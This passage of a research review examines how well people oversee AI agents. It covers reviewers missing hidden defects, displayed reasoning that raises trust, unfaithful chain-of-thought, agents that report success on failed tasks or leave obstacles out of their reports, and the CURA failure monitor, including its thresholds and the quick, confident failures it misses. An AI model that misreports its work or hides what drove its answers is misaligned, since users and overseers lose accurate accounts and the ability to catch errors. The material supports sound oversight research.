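People can also check an agent's work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran generic checks that could not reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A museum visitor makes a similar mistake by checking that the confirmation page exists without reading the date on it.

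The timing of a review may matter too. Sabouri and colleagues, who designed the spreadsheet agent that pauses after important changes, argue that an error that is easy to see at the step where it occurs can be invisible in the finished output. A guessed ticket price, for example, disappears into the total. But step-by-step review requires sustained attention. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work.

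### How displayed reasoning affects judgement

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people who know something the model doesn't, since the reasoning could show them where that knowledge is missing. The 752 participants played hiring managers. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, and they earned money for each correct decision.

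In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw ratings of the candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted more towards the correct answer than either of the other two ratings. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. Depending on their group, participants saw a brief version of the AI's reasoning, an extensive version or only the words "AI is thinking".

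| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI in the first 20 rounds | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement once participants knew more than the AI | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All groups relied less on the AI once they knew more than it did, but those who saw its reasoning adjusted less. Brief reasoning affected agreement about as much as extensive reasoning, so shortening the text did not solve the problem. People who saw the reasoning also had smaller gains in accuracy, partly because it had already made them slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds by leading them to agree more with an AI that was better at the task than they were.

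Given this result, the ticket buyer may have less of an advantage over people answering medical questions than it seemed. A user who knows that a friend can't arrive before three o'clock may still accept a two o'clock booking after reading a sensible explanation of why the agent chose that time.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in an AI's reasoning, which the hiring experiment did not. They planted errors in the AI's explanations of whether the behaviour in a scene, presented in text and a picture, was morally acceptable. Each of the 800 participants read one explanation and said whether its reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

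| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 15.5% in the first row are false alarms. People were less likely to report an error if they agreed with the verdict (correlation −0.29) or trusted the system (−0.45). When an explanation contained a planted error, people who missed it rated their trust at 3.12 on average, close to the rating for sound explanations, while those who reported it rated their trust at 1.99.

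These correlations may arise because people read less critically when they like the verdict, or because they turn against the verdict after finding an error. Park and colleagues do not claim to have shown that agreement makes people less attentive.

Randomly varying the tone showed that it affected how often people reported an error. With hedged wording, 50.4% of people reported one, compared with 47.0% for neutral and 40.5% for confident wording. Trust and agreement hardly changed.

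Missing steps matter most for agents' histories, because a reader has to notice something that isn't there. The aquarium agent did not consider whether the family lived in Washington, but no line of text looked wrong. Missing steps were also the most common fault when six AI models produced reasoning without planted errors. Having a second AI model check the reasoning does not easily solve the problem. When the researchers told a model to look specifically for missing steps, it found 90% of them but also raised false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

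Moral questions often lack a clear right answer, and readers may have thought some of the missing steps too obvious to mention. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used science and maths problems with definite answers, chosen to be too hard for most of the 125 participants. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, with one of five kinds of explanation.

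| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so they seem to have learned something from it. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, but their figures show a more favorable effect.

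People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against an answer. Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, so this was about seven fewer acceptances in 100 judgements than in the group that saw no explanation. A difference that small needs a larger test. An agent could easily apply the idea by adding the best reason to doubt its result, such as "I could not find a child's price".

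### Whether displayed reasoning shows what drove the answer

A reader can check every line of a model's reasoning and still be misled if the model reached its answer in some other way. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects what drove the answer. A common test is to add a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". If the model changes its answer, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both models date from early 2025.

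The paper also describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a normal calculation, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce it. Models also sometimes make a mistake in their written reasoning and correct it internally without mentioning the correction, so the answer is right even though the written steps are wrong.

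The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which leading models gave inconsistent answers to paired questions, such as "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The paper also found reasoning that gave no false reason but left out important parts of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model would do.

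However, models do sometimes use their written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to test whether the model's later text changes, and finds that how much the reasoning matters depends on the difficulty of the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) similarly reports that models rely more on their written reasoning when a problem needs more computation, or when they were trained specifically for reasoning. On easier problems, a model may reach an answer early and keep writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work that calls such text "performative".

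On easy steps, such as choosing a date or copying a price, the written reasoning may reveal least about what the model did. That could make it harder for people supervising agents to notice a wrong date or price.

Even faithful reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. An agent that wrongly assumes the museum's calendar starts on Sunday may state this assumption, follow it exactly and book the wrong day. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between measures of faithfulness and correct answers across models and datasets. Unfaithfulness in the final answer did tend to go with greater uncertainty about it, but ordinary users don't see measures of either.

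Users of the leading closed models usually don't see the original reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appears to be a summary, which can omit or change details.

The record of actions is more reliable, because the program can log each click exactly. But most histories mix these logs with sentences the model wrote, and the two can look alike. The participant with the wrong pizza order could not easily tell that "three items" was the agent's statement and not a count taken directly from the basket.

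### Making a long record easier to read

One response to these problems is to organise the text better. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a second AI model to divide displayed reasoning into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. Users see a summary of each phase and can open it to read the original text. One version shows the phases as expandable blocks, and the other places them along a timeline.

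Eighteen people used both visual versions and the raw text to study the reasoning behind three answers. They summarised the model's strategy better with the visual versions, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for the raw text. They also found the blocks significantly less demanding than the raw text. They were not noticeably faster.

The visual versions did not help people judge whether the answer was correct. Seventeen of 18 people judged this correctly with the raw text, 16 with the timeline and 17 with the blocks. The problems were so easy that they left almost no room for improvement. One only required adding 48 to half of 48. The study shows that people can understand the reasoning more easily with the visual versions, but not whether they would find more errors. Felder and colleagues also don't claim that the reasoning they display is faithful.

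Organising a history can help people locate an error once they know there is one. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a visual history called VibeTrace with the text log of the coding agent OpenCode. For each of ten recorded runs, participants answered a multiple-choice question about what had happened, where an error was or what had caused it. They answered more accurately and quickly with the visual history. But asking participants where an error was told them that there was one, a warning users don't get in daily use.

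### Showing evidence instead of an account of it

Another approach is to show users the evidence itself, so that they rely less on the agent's description of it. The HANSEL tool uses an AI model to find the web pages that support an agent's answer. It reopens them as live pages with the agent's search terms and filters in place, and highlights the important parts in red. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park when the user asked for Detroit, the user can see the wrong location in the search box and change it there.

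Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using either HANSEL or a chat window that linked to the agent's sources. Both versions also included the full history. Participants had to submit the right answer, correcting the agent's if necessary. They found the work easier with HANSEL, and when they succeeded, they took an average of 130 seconds with it and 168 without it. They submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it. That difference is small, so the evidence that HANSEL saves time is much stronger than the evidence that it helps people catch more errors.

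In a separate test, HANSEL found only 86% of the pages that the researchers considered necessary. It also sometimes treated the agent's reasoning as the content of a page. But a user who looks at a live page can at least see what the website shows, however the agent describes it.

Better access to evidence may also change attitudes more than behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that connects an AI's claims about research papers to the supporting evidence. Participants trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. Limited time may be part of the reason, since they had to learn the interface while doing a writing task.

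*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that coding agents provide a short evidence summary that separates what the agent claims from what its tools recorded. Each item would point to the step in the history that supports it. The summary would also state whether a test belonged to the project or was written by the agent, because "all tests passed" means little if the agent wrote an easy test for its own work. This would directly address the problem of the green ticks, but Estes and colleagues have not yet tested the summary with reviewers.

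### Showing what changed

Programmers often care more about what an agent did to their program than about how the agent did it. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that maps a program's parts and their connections after each round of changes. Colours show what is new, changed or gone since the previous version. Users can zoom in from the whole system to individual components.

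Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. One asked an agent to make an Android app "more robust". Rasoi's map showed that something had disappeared, and the developer discovered that the agent had removed a sound that warned users. Another asked an agent to split a web application into modules. The map showed no new modules, so the developer became suspicious, ran the program and found that the change had broken it. Both developers had a clear expectation to compare with the map, which made it easy to notice that something was missing.

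Ten of the 12 developers agreed that Rasoi made them more confident in their understanding of the program, but only two agreed that it increased their trust in the coding agent. One developer said it helped them "double-check the coding agent's changes". This is close to what an oversight tool should do, since the developers felt better able to judge the agent's work without becoming more willing to accept it.

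But the third Magentic-UI study showed that people can feel confident and still be wrong. Sahni and colleagues did not test how well the developers understood their programs or compare Rasoi with the line-by-line lists of changes that programmers already use. The coding agent also writes the description from which Rasoi draws the map, so if the agent leaves out a change, the map doesn't show it. Ordinary software can produce a line-by-line list directly from the files, so that list would include the change, but the developer would have to find it among the others.

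## Completion reports and warnings: whether users notice a failed task

Many users never open an agent's history or look at a map of its changes. They read the final message and move on if it contains a completion claim, which is the agent's own report that the task is done. If the claim is false, users have to discover the failure through their own checks or a warning from software that doesn't rely on the agent's report.

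### How often "done" is false

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested a computer-use agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop computer tasks. The agent used one model, qwen3.7-plus, to check whether each task was possible, plan it, and then carry it out in up to 100 steps. It fully solved 290 tasks, and its average score was 82.9, compared with a human reference score of 72.4.

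In 64 of the 71 failures, the agent reported success. Six other runs reached the 100-step limit, and the model provider's content filter stopped the last one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. Only 3 of the 64 false reports acknowledged an obstacle. OSWorld gives partial credit, and the published averages imply that the failed tasks earned only about 13% of the available score, so most were not near misses.

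A user would have learned almost nothing from this agent's claims of success. It claimed success in 331 runs, and 267 of those claims (80.7%) were true, about the same as its success rate across all runs (80.3%). The claims of a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, were more informative but less often true. It solved only 32.1% of the tasks, but 44.9% of its completion claims were correct.

The agent's written reasoning often contained signs of trouble that were missing from its report. In one run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles", and in another "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", but it reported success in both. Phrases that signalled difficulty or a change of approach appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, though failed runs were 2.4 times as long and so had more room for them. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that the agent was deceiving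 anyone on purpose.

Having the model check tasks before starting was more reliable. It rejected 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. Asking a model again at the end may not work as well, since the agents that reviewed finished code greatly overestimated its chance of success.

### Obstacles left out of the report

A report can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose the museum's site rejects the student card and the agent buys two full-price tickets. The report "I bought two tickets for Saturday at 14:00" is true, but the user won't learn about the lost discount unless they look at the total.

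OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, did worse than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, in two tests of whether a model mentions obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. On most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra, according to a summary by OpenAI that Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

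Extra instructions in OpenAI's Codex substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests that the same model may give fuller reports in one product than in another, which users can't tell from the model's name. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers also complained that GPT-6.2 ended tasks too soon, although OpenAI believes some of them missed last-minute improvements.

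### What users report about false accounts

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents, many of them about programming. They used a language model to find cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way the user did not expect, and identified 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. In 17.3% of the failures, the agent misrepresented something, and in 10.3% it gave a false account of its own actions. For example, one user later discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. In another 4.5% of failures, the agent handed the work back before finishing it.

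These shares don't show how common each failure is. People tend to post about what surprised or annoyed them, and they can't post about a false report they never discovered. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each rated five kinds of failure. There was practically no correlation between how often Reddit users described a kind of failure and how many survey participants had experienced it.

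The survey covered 23 kinds of failure. Participants generally expected the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (correlation −0.61), and they rated false accounts of the agent's actions as both serious and hard to notice. But in 178 of the 365 ratings, the participant had not experienced the failure. Participants who had not experienced a failure tended to expect it to be more serious than did those who had, and those who had not experienced it but thought it plausible also expected it to be harder to notice. These differences could account for some of the correlation.

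Participants often responded to misrepresentation by checking more of the agent's work themselves. Other failures could lead to the same habit. One participant whose agent had gone beyond its task now always reviews the code changes before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

### How people check work that looks finished

*Looks Fine to Me*, the study of 36 people mentioned in the previous section, shows how often such checks succeed. Each participant did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks in two, and failed them in the other two, where a comment pointed out the problem. The code had to pass these automatic checks before participants could hand in each task, but the instructions warned that they covered only basic functions.

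Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Here too, people's own doubts were a poor guide to what needed rechecking, because their average confidence was only slightly lower when they failed to fix a defect than when they fixed one (4.12 against 4.30 in the first three tasks, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the last three).

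Few participants skipped checking altogether. The table shows how far they got in the 71 tasks with a hidden defect.

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The biggest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code.

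One task shows how general checks can miss a defect. The agent wrote a program to add up a member's charges, but the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect. Only 1 of 12 fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, although average confidence on that task was 4.08. The 39% figure therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

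Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Participants with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

### What a visible failure changes

When the checks failed, participants readily identified the problem. The paper gives no success rate for these tasks, and a high rate would prove little, because nobody could submit the code until the checks passed. A failed check blocked participants as well as warning them, so a red message that users can close might have much less effect.

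Seeing the agent visibly fail did not clearly make participants more careful with its later work overall. They fixed 39% of hidden defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards. But they fixed 12 of 24 (50%) when the hidden defect came in the task right after the failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

One good result may be enough to make people relax again, which would fit the older research on complacency. But the first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six, and two more fixes in the second group would have raised its rate from 9% to 27%. The tasks also varied in difficulty, although the difference between the groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for this. They treat the result as suggestive, and a larger study could easily find a smaller effect.

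Feedback on real outcomes may have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of them recognised the defect. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Such feedback is also hard to provide for real agents, because somebody first has to find out which accepted results were wrong.

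### Computing a warning from an agent's behaviour

The checks in that study could fail visibly because programmers had written tests in advance. Most tasks people give agents have no such tests, so Kumar and colleagues built CURA, a monitor that looks for signs of trouble in how an agent works. CURA doesn't ask the agent how the task is going, so it avoids overconfident percentages. It needs neither the model's internal numbers nor a second language model.

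After each step, CURA updates six measurements:

- how many of the last ten steps included phrases such as "not working" or "different approach" in the agent's reasoning
- how unusual the step was in its duration, the amount of text written and the change on the screen, compared with the same type of action in successful runs
- how far the new screen differed from the one that a predictor trained on successful runs expected
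- how much text the model produced
- how the agent's visits were spread over different screens
- how different the screen was from those the agent had already seen

CURA then combines the measurements into a score for the step:

Sₜ = Σ ± (sⱼ,ₜ − μⱼ) ÷ σⱼ

Here sⱼ,ₜ is measurement j at step t, μⱼ is its usual value and σⱼ is its usual spread. The developers fix the plus or minus sign for each measurement in advance so that a higher score always means more risk. A single odd step means little, because a page may load slowly or the agent may try something once and recover. CURA therefore keeps a running sum:

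Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

The sum starts at zero and cannot fall below it. CURA raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 in the main test. Suppose the ticket agent clicks a button that doesn't respond, and this step scores 3.5. The sum rises to 3, because CURA subtracts 0.5 at each step. If six ordinary steps that score 0 follow, the sum returns to zero. But if the agent keeps clicking the button and every click scores 3.5, the sum rises by 3 each time and reaches 18 on the sixth click, which sets off the alarm.

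Sidekick, the coloured status window, resets its error count after one step that seems to work, while CURA's sum falls gradually. Kumar and colleagues also asked a language model to judge a single screenshot, and its judgements were no better than chance. Sidekick's model receives two screenshots, so that result doesn't show that Sidekick's method fails.

### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more alarms on runs that are going well. To choose a threshold, Kumar and colleagues set aside successful runs they had not used to build the measurements. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it in stages. At each stage, they counted how many of these runs would have set off the alarm and tested statistically whether the true false-alarm rate was within a chosen limit, such as 10%. They stopped at the first threshold that failed the test and used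 the one before it. The false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold stays within the limit with at least 95% probability, provided that future successful runs resemble those in the sample.

The method doesn't need examples of failed runs, which may be rare, but a company has to confirm that the runs it uses succeeded. If it took this agent's completion claims as proof, about one in five of the runs it counted as successful would be failures.

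The table shows the results for three limits.

| Limit on false alarms | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures flagged | Median steps between alarm and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

At the middle setting, CURA flagged 30 of the 71 failures, and half of those 30 with at least 31 steps remaining. This could give a person time to step in before the agent does something irreversible. Repeated tests used separate successful runs to build the monitor, set the threshold and measure false alarms. In these tests, the share of failures it flagged was three to five percentage points lower.

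Much of the warning comes from the length of the run. An alarm that went off after a fixed number of steps flagged 34% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, compared with 41% for CURA in the repeated tests. For finished runs, the total amount of text the model wrote separated failures from successes almost as well as CURA's full score (AUROC 0.80 against 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance). The elapsed time beside a step list is therefore a useful sign of possible failure if the user knows how long such a task normally takes.

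Some of the risk was measurable even before the agent acted. Measurements such as how long it spent checking whether the task was possible gave an AUROC of 0.69, which rose to 0.74 once the agent had a plan and 0.81 by step 15. An interface could therefore warn a user before the agent starts that a task looks difficult, although the early estimate would often be wrong.

### Failures that look like ordinary work

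CURA detects failures best in long, unproductive runs. At the middle setting, it flagged 61% of the failures in tasks that involved several applications, but only 22% of those in browser tasks and none in media player or document tasks. In the failures it missed, the agent typically stopped quickly, with little repetition, and confidently claimed to have completed the task.

An agent that mistakenly orders museum tickets for Sunday would often open the museum's site, click on Sunday without hesitation, fill in the form and report success. It would have no reason to write that something is "not working", and the run would take no longer than usual.

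In one document task, the agent's plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style, and the agent carried out the plan exactly. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When Kumar and colleagues gave the same agent the right content, it scored 0.99, and no irregularity in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. Catching this kind of failure requires checking the plan or the result. For the ticket order, that means comparing the museum's confirmation with the original request.

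The threshold also goes out of date. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the planning model with a stronger one, the false-alarm rate tripled. A company that updates its agent every few months would have to collect new successful runs and set the threshold again after each update. All these results come from one agent and 71 failures, so the rates for other agents could be quite different.

### How many alarms are real

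A false-alarm rate of 6.6% sounds low, but it doesn't mean that 93.4% of alarms are real. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the agent fails:

Share of real alarms = (f × d) ÷ (f × d + (1 − f) × a)

Here f is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures that the monitor flags, and a is the false-alarm rate. In the OSWorld test, CURA flagged 30 failed runs and about 19 successful ones, so about 61% of its alarms were correct.

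If a better agent fails in only 5% of runs and the monitor's two rates stay the same, then in 1,000 runs the monitor flags 21 of the 50 failures and 63 of the 950 successes. Only 21 of the 84 alarms, or 25%, are real. The table also includes an agent that fails in 1% of runs.

| Runs that fail | Real alarms per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real | Failures among runs without an alarm |
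|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.7% (OSWorld test) | 83 | 53 | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 21 | 63 | 25% | 3% |
| 1% | 4 | 65 | 6% | 0.6% |

As agents improve, the same monitor produces about as many false alarms but fewer real ones. A stricter threshold helps somewhat. With CURA's strictest setting and an agent that fails 5% of the time, 38% of alarms would be real, but the monitor would flag only 14 of every 50 failures. The true numbers could be worse, because a better agent may no longer get stuck in the long, repetitive runs that CURA detects, and its remaining failures would be mainly quick and quiet.

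A warning that is correct only a quarter of the time is still useful to someone who follows it up. Checking all 84 flagged runs would uncover 21 failures, while checking 84 runs at random would uncover about four. However, three out of four checks on flagged runs would find nothing wrong.

### How people respond to false alarms

People respond less to alarms that are often false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had people do a demanding task while responding to alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. Most of the others responded to nearly all or nearly none of the alarms.

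If users of the 5% agent did the same, they would follow up about a quarter of its alarms. Unless they could tell real alarms from false ones, they would find about 5 of the 21 failures that the monitor flagged. That is about 10% of all 50 failures, although the monitor detected 42% of them.

False alarms can also hurt performance more than missed failures. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in 2007 with 32 students, who did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. The students performed worse overall with an aid that tended to raise false alarms than with one that tended to miss problems. False alarms affected both how they responded to alarms and how much they relied on the aid when it was silent. Misses seemed to affect only how much they relied on it when it was silent.

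False alerts don't always lead people to ignore real ones. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts about possible collisions in American air traffic control, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored real ones or responded more slowly. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. These trained professionals were already watching the aircraft and could judge an alert against what they saw.

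Users of agents have usually been doing something else when an alarm appears, so they are less able to dismiss a false one at a glance. Showing what triggered it could partly make up for this. A user can check "The agent has clicked the same button nine times" against a screenshot in a few seconds, while checking "High risk" could require reading the whole history. CURA could report some of these triggers from its measurements, but it can't reliably identify what kind of failure has occurred.

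Acting on every alarm automatically isn't a good alternative. In a simulation that stopped each run at the alarm, the agent's success rate fell from 80.3% to 72.3%, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Kumar and colleagues got better results by calling in a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 5, which looked at the recent steps and then gave the agent a short correction or made it plan again. They reran 70 of the failed tasks this way. The alarm went off in 38 of them, and 23 tasks succeeded, though a second attempt alone might have rescued some. They also reran 46 tasks that had originally succeeded despite an alarm, and 8 of those now failed. Chance differences between runs may explain some of these failures too, but responding to a false alarm can make a task fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

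### When no alarm sounds

Kumar and colleagues did not test CURA as a display for people, which leaves open how users would react to its alarms and how they would interpret the absence of one. In the OSWorld test, 13% of the runs without an alarm had failed. A user who assumed that no alarm meant success would accept all of these failed runs.

A working alarm could make oversight worse. Of the hypothetical 100 ticket orders, 10 of them wrong, an alarm with CURA's rates would flag about four of the wrong orders and six of the right ones.

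| What the user checks | Orders checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 60 orders at random, with no alarm | 60 | 6 |
| Only the orders with an alarm | 10 | 4 |
| The orders with an alarm and 50 others at random | 60 | 7 |

The alarm makes each check more likely to find an error, but a user who stops checking unflagged orders catches fewer errors overall. If the alarm detected only 22% of the errors, as it did in browser tasks, a user who checked only flagged orders would catch about two of the ten. This may still be reasonable when errors do little harm and time is short, as long as the user knows they will miss more errors.

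*Looks Fine to Me* offers indirect evidence that the absence of a warning reassures people. In the tasks with hidden defects, the automatic checks passed, so participants received no warning. They knew the checks were incomplete, yet one explained that when the example and the checks had both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". The study had no group without automatic checks, so it can't show how many defects people missed because the checks passed. Some of Sidekick's participants had a similar impression of the status window that never changed colour.

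Designers can reduce this risk by changing how they show a run that raised no alarm. A green tick would mislead users just as ticks based on the agent's own account do. "No unusual behaviour; order not checked" would be more accurate, though users may stop reading it after the first few runs. Mittal and colleagues recommend that interfaces provide evidence from the system itself after a run, such as screenshots or a short video replay. For a ticket order, a screenshot of the museum's confirmation page with the date enlarged would let the user catch the wrong day even if neither the agent nor the monitor had detected the error.
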